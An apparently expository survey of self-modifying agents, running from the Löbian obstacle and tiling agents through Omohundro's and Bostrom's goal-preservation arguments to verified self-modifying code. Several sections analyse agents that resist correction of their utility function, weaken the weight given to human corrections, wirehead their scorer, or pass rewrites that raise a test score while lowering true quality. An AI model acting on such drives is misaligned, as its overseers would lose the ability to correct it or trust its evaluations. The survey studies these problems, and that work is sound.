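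All these certificates cover only average scores on a stated set of tasks, whereas a target theorem covers the machine's entire future, including later rewrites. Wu and colleagues also put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate can alter, and their guarantee no longer holds if anything changes that layer. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies similar tests to an agent that edits its own step budget and strategy instructions. The individual tests have known guarantees, but Sengupta doesn't prove that the combination is safe when the agent proposing the edits may exploit any slack in the tests.

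### The Löbian obstacle

Even with unlimited computing time, an agent that demands proofs would run into a problem when replacing its own prover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that share its goal and way of reasoning, and those successors then do the same, like one tile repeated across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also required Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in which an agent has to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. An agent that could work out all of its successor's decisions in advance would have little reason to build it.

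The obstacle comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Numbers can encode proofs, so $T$ can express statements about its own proofs. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and write $\Box\varphi$ for the sentence, in the language of $T$, that a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$ exists. Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

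The theory $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. This is surprising because anyone who trusts $T$ believes that implication for every $\varphi$.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$. But $T$ has a proof of $\varphi$ exactly when the enlarged system is inconsistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

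Let $G$ be the courier's requirement that no parcel ever breaks. The editor approves an action $b$ only if it finds a proof in $T$ of $b \rightarrow G$. Suppose the proposed action is to install a faster editor that uses the same rule and the same $T$.

1. By reading the new editor's code, the old editor can prove that if the new editor does $b$, then $\Box(b \rightarrow G)$.
2. To approve the switch, it has to prove that if the new editor does $b$, then $G$.
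3. Getting from the first statement to the second takes $\Box(b \rightarrow G) \rightarrow (b \rightarrow G)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions where it already proves $b \rightarrow G$.
5. For any other action, the old editor would have to show that the new one will never find a proof, and so will never do $b$. But if $T$ could prove that even one statement has no proof in $T$, it would have proved its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything.

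The old editor can still approve a successor that chooses from a short list of actions, by proving each one safe beforehand. It can't approve the successor on the grounds that the successor checks its actions properly. It doesn't help to add $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ to $T$ as an axiom for every $\varphi$, with $\Box$ now meaning proof in the enlarged system. Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged system, which would therefore prove every sentence, including $0 = 1$, and approve every action.

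This is a problem for the Gödel machine. Even a change as simple as doubling the searcher's speed affects which rewrites it will find later. To show that those rewrites will be good, the machine seems to need the premise that whatever the searcher proves is true. The global optimality theorem still holds, but it may apply to few rewrites of the searcher. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle in his interview with MIRI. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove this hurdle, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

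### Trust that runs out

A system can prove that a weaker system is reliable. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ together with the axioms "if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for every $\varphi$. The same step takes $T_1$ to $T_2$, and $T_2$ to $T_3$. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each system proves the reliability only of systems below it.

Suppose the courier's first editor uses $T_3$ and considers a successor that uses $T_2$. The first editor proves that the successor does $b$ only if $T_2$ proves $b \rightarrow G$. One of the extra axioms in $T_3$ then lets it infer $b \rightarrow G$, so it approves the switch. Later rewrites need no separate treatment, because installing the next editor is another action the successor must justify in $T_2$.

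| Editor | Proof system | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T_3$ | one that uses $T_2$ |
| 2 | $T_2$ | one that uses $T_1$ |
| 3 | $T_1$ | one that uses $T_0$ |
| 4 | $T_0$ | none in the hierarchy |

After three rewrites the courier has an editor that can't approve another one like itself. Each editor can also prove less than the one before. For instance, $T_3$ proves that $T_2$ is consistent, which $T_2$ can't prove. Starting at $T_{100}$ would allow a hundred rewrites before the courier reached the same point.

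### Ways round the obstacle

*Parametric polymorphism* replaces the number of the level with a symbol, $\kappa$, that stands for an unspecified natural number. The system $T$ gets an axiom for every statement $\varphi(\kappa)$:

$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

So $T$ trusts its own theorems after lowering $\kappa$ by one. Suppose each editor must prove that its action leads to no breakages for the next $\kappa$ days. Today's editor considers a successor that takes over tomorrow under the same rule. By the axiom, the successor's proofs guarantee $\kappa - 1$ days without breakages, starting tomorrow. Today's editor checks the first day itself, which brings the total to $\kappa$ days, so it can approve the switch. The successor uses the full system $T$ and can repeat the argument. A comment on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with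 transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent never discovers what $\kappa$ is, so it never reaches a level at which it has to stop.

This works because the goal of avoiding breakages can be divided into days. If the goal is that a particular letter arrives eventually, the parent has no day to add back, so it ends up with a weaker guarantee than its successor had. The same loss occurs in plain mathematics. When a colleague that uses $T$ proves a theorem that does not contain $\kappa$, the agent can conclude only that the theorem holds if $\kappa$ is greater than zero.

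In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related principle, "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$", in HOL4, one of several widely used proof-checking programs built on higher-order logic. They did this by constructing a model inside the logic in which all of the logic's own axioms hold. The logic can't prove that such a model exists, so they had to assume a "large cardinal", an infinite set far larger than any the logic supplies. To let successors go on trusting their own successors, they assumed an endless hierarchy of such sets. Their result shows that software can carry out this kind of reasoning, but the system must accept a series of assumptions without proof, each stronger than the last.

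A system can also accept a rewrite without proof that the new version's conclusions are true. When Milawa, a theorem prover, replaces its own proof checker, it has to show only that anything the new checker accepts could have been proved with the old one.

Giving up certainty helps more. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues made the most of this in *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The probabilities behave like prices in a market, and no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount. If $P_n(\varphi)$ is the probability of $\varphi$ on day $n$, and $m$ is a suitable later day,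 then the self-trust result is roughly

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If a reasoner supposes that it will later give $\varphi$ a probability above 90%, it already gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least about 90% on that supposition. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly to handle self-referential sentences such as "the probability of this sentence is below 90%".

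The approximation becomes good only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for any problem of interest. Demski and colleagues point out that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything. The result also covers only beliefs, so a courier could trust tomorrow's editor to estimate breakages accurately and still have no assurance that the editor will try to prevent them.

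### Agents that trust their later choices

Demski and colleagues turn from beliefs to decisions. They say one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory. These agents maximise expected utility by asking what they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in.

If such an agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, trusting its later self is almost trivial. Any policy that includes self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't, so if rewards depend only on behaviour, self-modification has no advantage. But this agent has worked out all its later choices in advance, which Vingean reflection rules out.

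An agent that decides one step at a time can get stuck with a poor outcome. Suppose it will press a button twice, with its memory wiped in between, and earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now, though it would earn more by modifying itself to always press green. The paper's strongest theorem excludes such cases by assumption. Under that assumption, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it knows only that its later self will follow the same decision rule, not which actions it will choose.

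The other assumptions are also strong. A modification may change only one response to one observation. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as the best available option, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, instead uses estimates that a logical inductor improves over time. The agent doesn't strictly prefer to change, but it may still make changes it regards as neutral.

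### The case for accepting evidence

Engineers test a software update, release it gradually and withdraw it if something breaks, without first proving that it is safe. One could argue that self-improving systems can do the same, and this is a strong reply to the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem limits what $T$ can prove about $T$, but Wu and colleagues' gate runs the successor and compares scores, which doesn't require a proof that the successor reasons soundly. Since the gate never changes, no version has to approve a new one. Designers could do something similar with proofs by freezing the proof checker and requiring each rewrite to meet a fixed specification. People outside the system could then argue that every accepted rewrite meets the specification, and the system would never have to prove that about itself.

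Those who want proofs reply that errors accumulate. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of getting through 100 of them safely is about 37%, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000. A fixed error budget prevents this but makes each new test harder to pass. In Wu and colleagues' calculations, a candidate with a modest real advantage passes 28.7% of the time at the ordinary 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time if it is the tenth candidate tested. They also prove that if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, a machine with a lifetime error budget will make only finitely many rewrites. The editor with $T_0$ faces a similar limit, but this machine can postpone its own by gathering more evidence.

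*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) also uses self-reference to show that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. In the proof, a program counts as good if it outputs 1, and the current version outputs 0. A candidate runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program no better than the current version or rejects an improvement. The same limit holds for a gate that makes random choices, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. A proof-based gate never accepts a non-improvement if its axioms are true, but it misses some real improvements.

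Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by giving the gate a finite list of candidates and a fixed number of steps to run each one. The guarantees then apply only to the score that the gate can compute in those steps. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each update raises this score and lowers the true one. For example, a gate for courier routes that simulates 30 days could approve a series of faster routes that each wear out the vans' brakes a little sooner, as long as no brake fails within the 30 days.

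## When an agent would choose to keep its utility function

The Gödel machine evaluates any new utility function by the old one because Schmidhuber designed it that way. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, presented 2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would come to protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

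Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) briefly gives the argument for why an agent would keep its utility function. A faster algorithm benefits an agent for the rest of its life, and a change that subtly alters its goals does damage for just as long. If a malicious programmer got a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, the agent would spend its future working against what it now wants. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to leave its utility function alone and to study itself carefully before changing anything else.

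In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, so the courier should drop the subgoal of using the ring road once it learns the road is closed. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity more basic than survival for software agents, because an agent that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, provided the others pursue the same goal. He also concedes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

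Omohundro and Bostrom both assume that an agent judges the future by its current utility function. It is easy to build an agent that judges the future some other way, even though the assumption sounds natural.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent makes two choices at every step. It picks an action in the world, and it picks the utility function it will have at the next step. (In a second version, it picks its whole next policy, the rule that selects its actions.) It can make any such change at any time. The environment responds with a percept, which is whatever the agent then observes. A utility function $u$ gives each history of actions and percepts a number between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later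 steps count for less. The value of a choice at step $t$ is then

$$E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u(h_k)\right],$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$. This formula doesn't specify which utility function evaluates $h_k$, or which policy the agent expects to be choosing its actions by then. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they fill these gaps:

- A *hedonistic* agent evaluates each future step by the utility function it will have at that point.
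- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, and predicts the future as if its current policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it installs.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function, and predicts what it will actually do after the rewrite.

Suppose the courier's business has grown. Today's worker delivers 100 parcels a day and damages 4, for a score of $100 - 5 \times 4 = 80$. The editor is considering two rewrites. A better worker would deliver 104 parcels and damage 3, for a score of $104 - 15 = 89$. A new scorer would return 1,000 whatever happened, and since the worker would then gain nothing by delivering, the vans would stay in the depot. The three agents would expect these daily scores:

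| Rewrite | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Better worker | 89 | 80 | 89 |
| Scorer that returns 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 0 |

(Dividing by 1,000 puts the scores in the model's range. The formal definition of a hedonistic agent also makes it overlook changes in its own behaviour, which would turn the 89 in its column into 80, but its choice is the same either way.)

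A hedonistic agent would change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that switches to a utility function that gives every history the maximum score. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it change its utility function with a command. After switching to the maximum score, it would have no reason to play well, and in the worst case it would care only about surviving to keep receiving that score. Eurisko had a related problem with rules that gained credit they hadn't earned.

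The ignorant agent assigns the same value to all three options, so it may choose any of them. It could ruin its scorer by accident, since nothing in its calculations prevents this. Designers can easily build such an agent without meaning to, by giving it a model of the world in which its actions affect everything except itself.

The realistic agent installs the better worker. It rejects the new scorer because adopting it would lead to days with no deliveries and no damage, which the agent's current formula scores as 0.

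### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's first policy, and let $Q_1(h, a)$ be the realistic value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, according to the agent's first utility function. The theorem states that if $\pi_1$ is optimal by this measure, then for whatever policy $\pi_t$ the agent has at a later step,

$$Q_1\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big).$$

However the agent has rewritten itself, it acts as well by its original standard as its original policy would have.

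The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose an optimal policy is choosing its successor, and one candidate would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so installing that candidate has strictly lower value than taking the same action in the world and installing $\pi_1$. An optimal policy therefore doesn't install it. The successor it does install is also optimal along the path the agent actually follows, so the same argument applies at the next step.

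In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard had already argued that agents able to change their utility functions would not choose to. His agent modifies itself only if the change is strictly better. Everitt and colleagues object that his argument shows only that some optimal policy makes no modifications, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random. It allows the scorer's code to change, and even the function the code computes, as long as the resulting behaviour serves the original function equally well.

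Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, since the definition builds in the original standard. The theorem therefore depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the agent starts out optimal and knows what each rewrite would do. An optimal courier would have no better worker to install, so the theorem rules out harmful rewrites but doesn't explain how an imperfect agent should improve. The theorem also covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs, so the realistic chess agent might still rewrite the program that reports who won.

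Another assumption, modification-independence, is that a rewrite affects the agent's utility and the environment's response only through the actions that follow from it. Omohundro lists three exceptions to his own argument, and all of them break this assumption. A utility function could refer to its own stored form, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the stored function is zero. Storing the function could take so much memory that the agent would benefit from deleting parts it will probably never use. An agent could also benefit from changing its goals where others can see them, for instance by adding a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, to deter attackers.

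The last exception seems the most likely to matter. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that it would usually arise under three conditions: the agent expects that changing its utility function would serve the old one better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. (The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.)

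Suppose a glassmaker offers the courier a large contract if its scorer subtracts 10 for each damaged parcel, and insists on inspecting the code. With the contract and more careful driving, the courier would deliver 110 parcels and damage 1. That outcome scores 105 under the old scorer, so a courier that foresees the glassmaker's response would change its scorer. A promise to drive carefully might not have been enough, because the glassmaker could see that faster driving might score higher under the old scorer once the courier had the contract. Miller and colleagues expect an agent much more powerful than everyone else to have no such reason to change, but suggest that agents in fierce competition might give up almost all of their original goals.

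### An agent that protects only its code

An agent can protect its utility function perfectly and still be useless to its designers. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave several kinds of agent access to a delusion box, and then also let the environment read and overwrite each agent's program. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, an agent that learns from rewards behaves exactly like one whose only task is to preserve its own code. This is because the box can supply the highest reward at every step, which leaves damage to the agent's program as the only threat to its rewards. The text and function of its goal are both safe, but the agent no longer does what its designers meant the rewards to encourage.

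The box also undermined an agent that pursued a particular goal and one that tried to predict its inputs. Only an agent that sought knowledge behaved as intended, because such an agent learns nothing about the world from inputs it has made up.

Orseau and Ring (2012) went further and defined intelligence for an agent that is entirely part of its environment, which runs the agent and can modify it. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model to study agents that approve rewrites by proof, and describes a difficulty close to the Löbian obstacle.

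### Small mistakes that grow

No real system chooses optimally every time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that even a nearly optimal agent can end up with a goal far from its original one.

They define an $\varepsilon$-optimiser as an agent whose choices cost it at most $\varepsilon$ in expected discounted utility, compared with the best it could do. With at most one unit of utility per step, the most that any agent can expect is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent can modify itself, its policy at step $t$ may fall short of its original policy by as much as

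$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Discounting shrinks a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The first version of the agent tolerates losses of up to $\varepsilon$ after discounting to step 1, so $\delta$ can grow to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and steps of one day. On day 1, the courier could install a successor that works perfectly for 66 days and then never delivers another parcel. The loss is the full 10 units on day 67, but less than 0.01 when discounted to day 1. Tětek and colleagues use a construction like this to show that their bound is almost exact. By contrast, a courier that can't rewrite itself, and whose choices stay within 0.01 of the best each day, won't stop on day 67, because it would then lose 10 units. A more patient courier, with $\gamma = 0.99$, would decline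 more slowly, because its successor would have to work for 917 days before stopping.

Other imperfections don't grow like this. Tětek and colleagues also consider perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or too low a discount factor. If the utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With the same numbers, this bound is 0.2 on both day 1 and day 1,000. Such an agent installs only successors that do as well by its own mistaken standard, so the error persists but doesn't grow.

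The exponential loss is a worst case, in which the agent makes the most damaging mistake it can tolerate and nobody corrects it. By the agent's own discounted standard, the loss never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The loss matters mainly if the designers care about day 67 as much as day 1 and added discounting only to make planning easier. The result removes a guarantee but does not estimate how fast real agents would drift.

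### Raising utility and remaining able to learn

A realistic agent must also judge rewrites on limited evidence, and a rewrite that looks good on that evidence can make it harder for the agent to learn more. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension.

In their example, an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. A polynomial of degree $d$ can reproduce any labelling of $d + 1$ points. With 20 data points and degree 19, the agent will fit its data perfectly even if the labels came from coin tosses, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will label new points correctly.

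The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues consider the set of all rules an agent could reach through its own rewrites. If this set has a finite VC dimension, then with enough data a learner can reliably come close to the best rule in it, whatever process generates the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, no amount of data is enough for every process. Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately doesn't guarantee that the whole set has a finite one, because many simple sets of rules can combine into a very complex set.

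Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" test for rewrites. A rewrite passes if it lowers the agent's error on held-out data by a margin that allows for chance, and if the new rules belong to a family whose VC dimension the designers capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount $\tau$. If the error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, setting $\tau$ to 2 percentage points allows at most ten rewrites. As with Wu and colleagues' statistical certificates, the guarantee depends on protecting the test from the agent. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved the regress that arises because whatever protects the test also needs protection.

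The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees for data from an unchanging source. Large neural networks often learn well where such guarantees are useless, so an agent that crosses the boundary may still learn. The proof that an agent will repeatedly choose to cross it also assumes a utility function that rewards complexity for its own sake. I think the result is a better reason to limit rewrites than to expect learning to collapse. It relates to goals indirectly, since an agent that can't learn from new evidence can't discover that its goal is mistaken.

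### When the goal is wrong

Suppose the courier has installed the better worker, and its designers then realise that a damaged parcel should cost 20 points. With the corrected scorer, the courier would drive more slowly, delivering 90 parcels and damaging 1. That routine would score 70 under the corrected scorer, compared with $104 - 20 \times 3 = 44$ for the present routine. But the courier's current scorer gives 85 to the slower routine and 89 to the present one, so a realistic agent would resist the correction. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents. Accepting such corrections is usually called corrigibility.

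They also warn that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want, a realistic agent has a reason to switch off the learning, because its later versions will pursue something other than what it wants now. It may switch off exploration for a similar reason, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a version of the problem that would be harder to notice. In it, an agent learns from success at its task and from human corrections, and it can change the weight it gives to each. If corrections tend to reduce its utility, it has a reason to lower their weight towards zero. It would still look competent and might keep improving at its task, but each correction would have less effect than the last. Wang and colleagues call an agent *teachable* if it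 can still absorb corrections after any sequence of self-rewrites it is allowed to make. Their argument is mostly conceptual, with one small experiment on synthetic data.

One possible remedy is to make revision part of the goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent's definition can include changes to its utility function, so that the agent doesn't choose these changes as actions. It also shows that one proposal for learning values is equivalent to using a single utility function that never changes. The courier's fixed function might be "deliveries minus damage, with damage penalized at whatever rate the evidence shows customers want". The penalty could then rise from 5 to 20 without changing the goal, and a realistic agent would have no reason to prevent it. The designers would still have to specify correctly what counts as evidence, because the agent would resist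 changes to that part of the function.

### Goals that change by rule

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) treats gradual change of goals as a reasonable aim alongside stability. Goertzel doubts that immutable components would work in a system as capable as a person. He argues that the adaptable parts would find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system could persuade or bribe people to change them. He also thinks human values are too ambiguous and changeable for an exact copy of them to make a coherent goal. Omohundro similarly expects capable systems to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. Both base their predictions on general arguments, not experiments.

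Goertzel's alternative is a metagoal, a goal about how the system's other goals may change. His simplest metagoals rely on the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose a rule $F$ turns each state of a system into the next, and always brings any two states closer together:

$$d\big(F(x), F(y)\big) \le c\, d(x, y), \quad \text{with } c < 1.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between states. Under suitable conditions, applying $F$ repeatedly leads to the same fixpoint from any starting state. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over the states of an AI system, but a single number is enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose the courier revises its damage penalty $p$ every month by the rule $F(p) = 0.75p + 5$. Starting from 5, the penalty rises to 8.75, then about 11.6, then about 13.7, and approaches 20 in smaller and smaller steps. Starting from 60, it falls towards 20.

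The theorem guarantees that the penalty settles on some value, but that value may not be a good one. For example, the rule $F(p) = 0.75p$ satisfies the same condition and takes the penalty to 0.

For goals that keep changing at a moderate pace, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem. It guarantees a fixpoint under different conditions but gives no method for finding it, so he turns to approximations. In his most flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure of how far the goals have moved can also change. He requires these changes to be gradual too, but many gradual changes to the measure could eventually let a drastic change of goal count as a small one. Goertzel calls his proofs rough sketches and doesn't expect a complete solution that is both general and realistic.

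A metagoal also has to be in place from the start. A realistic courier that values only its current score would refuse to adopt the rule that raises its penalty to 20, because following the rule would lower its score under the current scorer. If the courier already values changing its penalty by that rule, Omohundro's argument applies to the rule instead, and the courier has a reason to resist anyone who tries to replace the rule.

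## Machine-checked proofs about code that changes

The agents in these theorems are mathematical models, and they can be described without specifying how their code is stored in a computer's memory. Other researchers have proved properties of real programs that change while they run, and have used software to check every step of the proofs. Most of their theorems state that a change preserved some precisely defined property.

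### Putting the instructions into the invariant

Proofs about programs often use Hoare triples, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

A Hoare triple, written $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$, means that if the precondition $P$ holds and the code $C$ runs, the postcondition $Q$ holds afterwards. Standard Hoare logic treats $C$ as fixed text, so the method fails if $C$ overwrites itself. The remedy is to treat instructions as data and describe them in $P$ and $Q$, along with the rest of memory.

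The 1940s loop adds up cells 200 to 299 by raising the address inside its own "add" instruction. Its invariant has two parts. After $k$ passes, the total equals the sum of the first $k$ cells, and the "add" instruction contains the address $200 + k$. This formula describes the instruction on every pass, even though its text changes each time. Both parts are true at the start, when $k = 0$. If both are true after $k$ passes, the next pass adds cell $200 + k$ and raises the address by one, so both are true after $k + 1$ passes. The total is therefore correct after 100 passes.

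In a larger program, any write to memory might hit an instruction somewhere, and a proof that had to mention every instruction would be hopeless. Separation logic deals with this by writing $P * R$ when $P$ and $R$ describe separate parts of the machine's state. Its frame rule states that if $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ holds, then so does $\{P * R\}\,C\,\{Q * R\}$, so whatever $C$ doesn't touch stays as it was. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), combines this with code as data:

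$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\} \;=\; \{P * \text{code}\; C\}\; \emptyset\; \{Q * \text{code}\; C\}$$

The symbol $\emptyset$ means that nothing remains in the middle as fixed text.

A proof in this style that the courier's scorer returns delivered − 5 × damaged must include in $C$ every instruction the scorer runs, even those in the multiplication routine. If the editor swaps in the faster multiplication that keeps only four digits, the proof no longer applies, even though the scorer's own code hasn't changed.

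### Two versions at one address

In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a general method for proofs about code that changes, called certified self-modifying code, and checked it in the Coq proof assistant. As Myreen describes it, the method divides a program into blocks that may overlap in memory and need not always be present. Whenever the program starts running a block at an address, one of the blocks specified for that address must be there.

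One of their small examples works on two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

1. `main` compares $a$ with $b$. If they are equal it jumps to `modify`, and otherwise it goes on to `target`.
2. `target` copies $b$ into $a$, and the program ends.
3. `modify` overwrites the copying instruction in `target` with one that adds 1 to $a$, then jumps to `target`.

Starting with 3 and 7, the program ends with $a = 7$. Starting with 7 and 7, it ends with $a = 8$.

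No single description of `target` is right for both runs, so the proof treats its two possible contents as separate blocks. The first requires the copying instruction to be in memory and guarantees $a = b$. The second requires the adding instruction to be in memory and $a = b$ to hold beforehand, and guarantees $a = b + 1$. Every jump to `target` needs a proof that one of the two blocks is in memory and that its precondition holds. `main` has written nothing when it jumps, so it reaches the first block. `modify` has just installed the second block and runs only if $a = b$, so that block's precondition holds. Nothing else writes to that address, so the proof covers every version that can arise.

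These proofs show only that if the program finishes, its result is right. They also leave out the instruction cache, a small fast memory where a processor keeps copies of instructions. After a program overwrites an instruction, the processor may go on running the old copy.

### A compiler that rewrites its own jumps

A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Myreen verified two of them for a toy language with eight instructions, using a model of the processor that includes the cache. The first compiler translates the whole program and then runs it. The second translates each section only when execution first reaches it, which requires self-modifying code. Every jump begins as a call that passes the target instruction's number to the code generator. The generator translates the section at that target if necessary, then replaces the call with a direct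 jump.

The compiler keeps a table $j$, in which $j(p)$ is the address of the machine code for instruction $p$. The central part of the invariant is that, for every jump to $p$, the bytes in memory either call the generator with the number $p$ or jump straight to $j(p)$. A seven-instruction program for finding greatest common divisors has six such places, so memory could hold up to 64 combinations of calls and jumps, depending on which branches the program takes for its input. Without listing these combinations, Myreen proves that each step preserves the either-or condition, whether the step runs translated code or the generator.

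The resulting theorem is that the machine code always finishes with the answer the toy language's definition prescribes, if the toy program finishes and there is enough memory. This is preservation in the sense of *same function*. Letting the code change during the run roughly doubled the length of the proof scripts, from 1,231 lines for the first compiler to 2,550 for the second.

The theorem is about a model of the processor. Intel's manual is vague about which jumps make it safe to run newly written code, so Myreen assumed that only jumps to an address held in a register do. Like Myreen's work, *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) represents programs as instructions in memory that may alter themselves. It also explicitly lists what each program may change. Relational logics compare two programs, so they are suited to checking whether a new version behaves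 like the old one.

### Updating a program without stopping it

Dynamic software updating replaces a program's code while it runs, which suits systems that can't easily shut down for each new version, such as telephone networks and payment systems. The programmer writes the new code and a *state transformer*, which converts the program's current data into the form the new version uses. The programmer also marks the points where an update may happen.

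For such updates, researchers most often guarantee type safety, which rules out errors such as treating text as a number. Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues, in *Mutatis Mutandis* (2007), let an update change types and still guarantee that the updated program is type-correct. But suppose the courier's old version stores the pair (delivered, damaged), the new one expects (damaged, delivered), and the state transformer copies the pair without swapping it. Both entries are numbers, so the update is type-safe, but a day with 40 deliveries and 4 damaged parcels now scores $4 - 5 \times 40 = -196$ instead of 20.

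Choosing the moment is a separate problem, because a function may be halfway through its work when the update arrives. Hayden, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety Using Efficient Systematic Testing*, compared three rules:

- never update a function that is running
- update a running function only if this is provably type-safe
- update only in the main loops that a programmer has picked out by hand

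"Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety Using Systematic Testing" compared three rules for when a running program may be updated. It applied updates to three server programs at every distinct update point that the programs' test suites reached. All three rules prevented most failures, but only the rule that limited updates to points hand-picked by developers prevented all of them. That rule also took developers the least effort and delayed updates very little.

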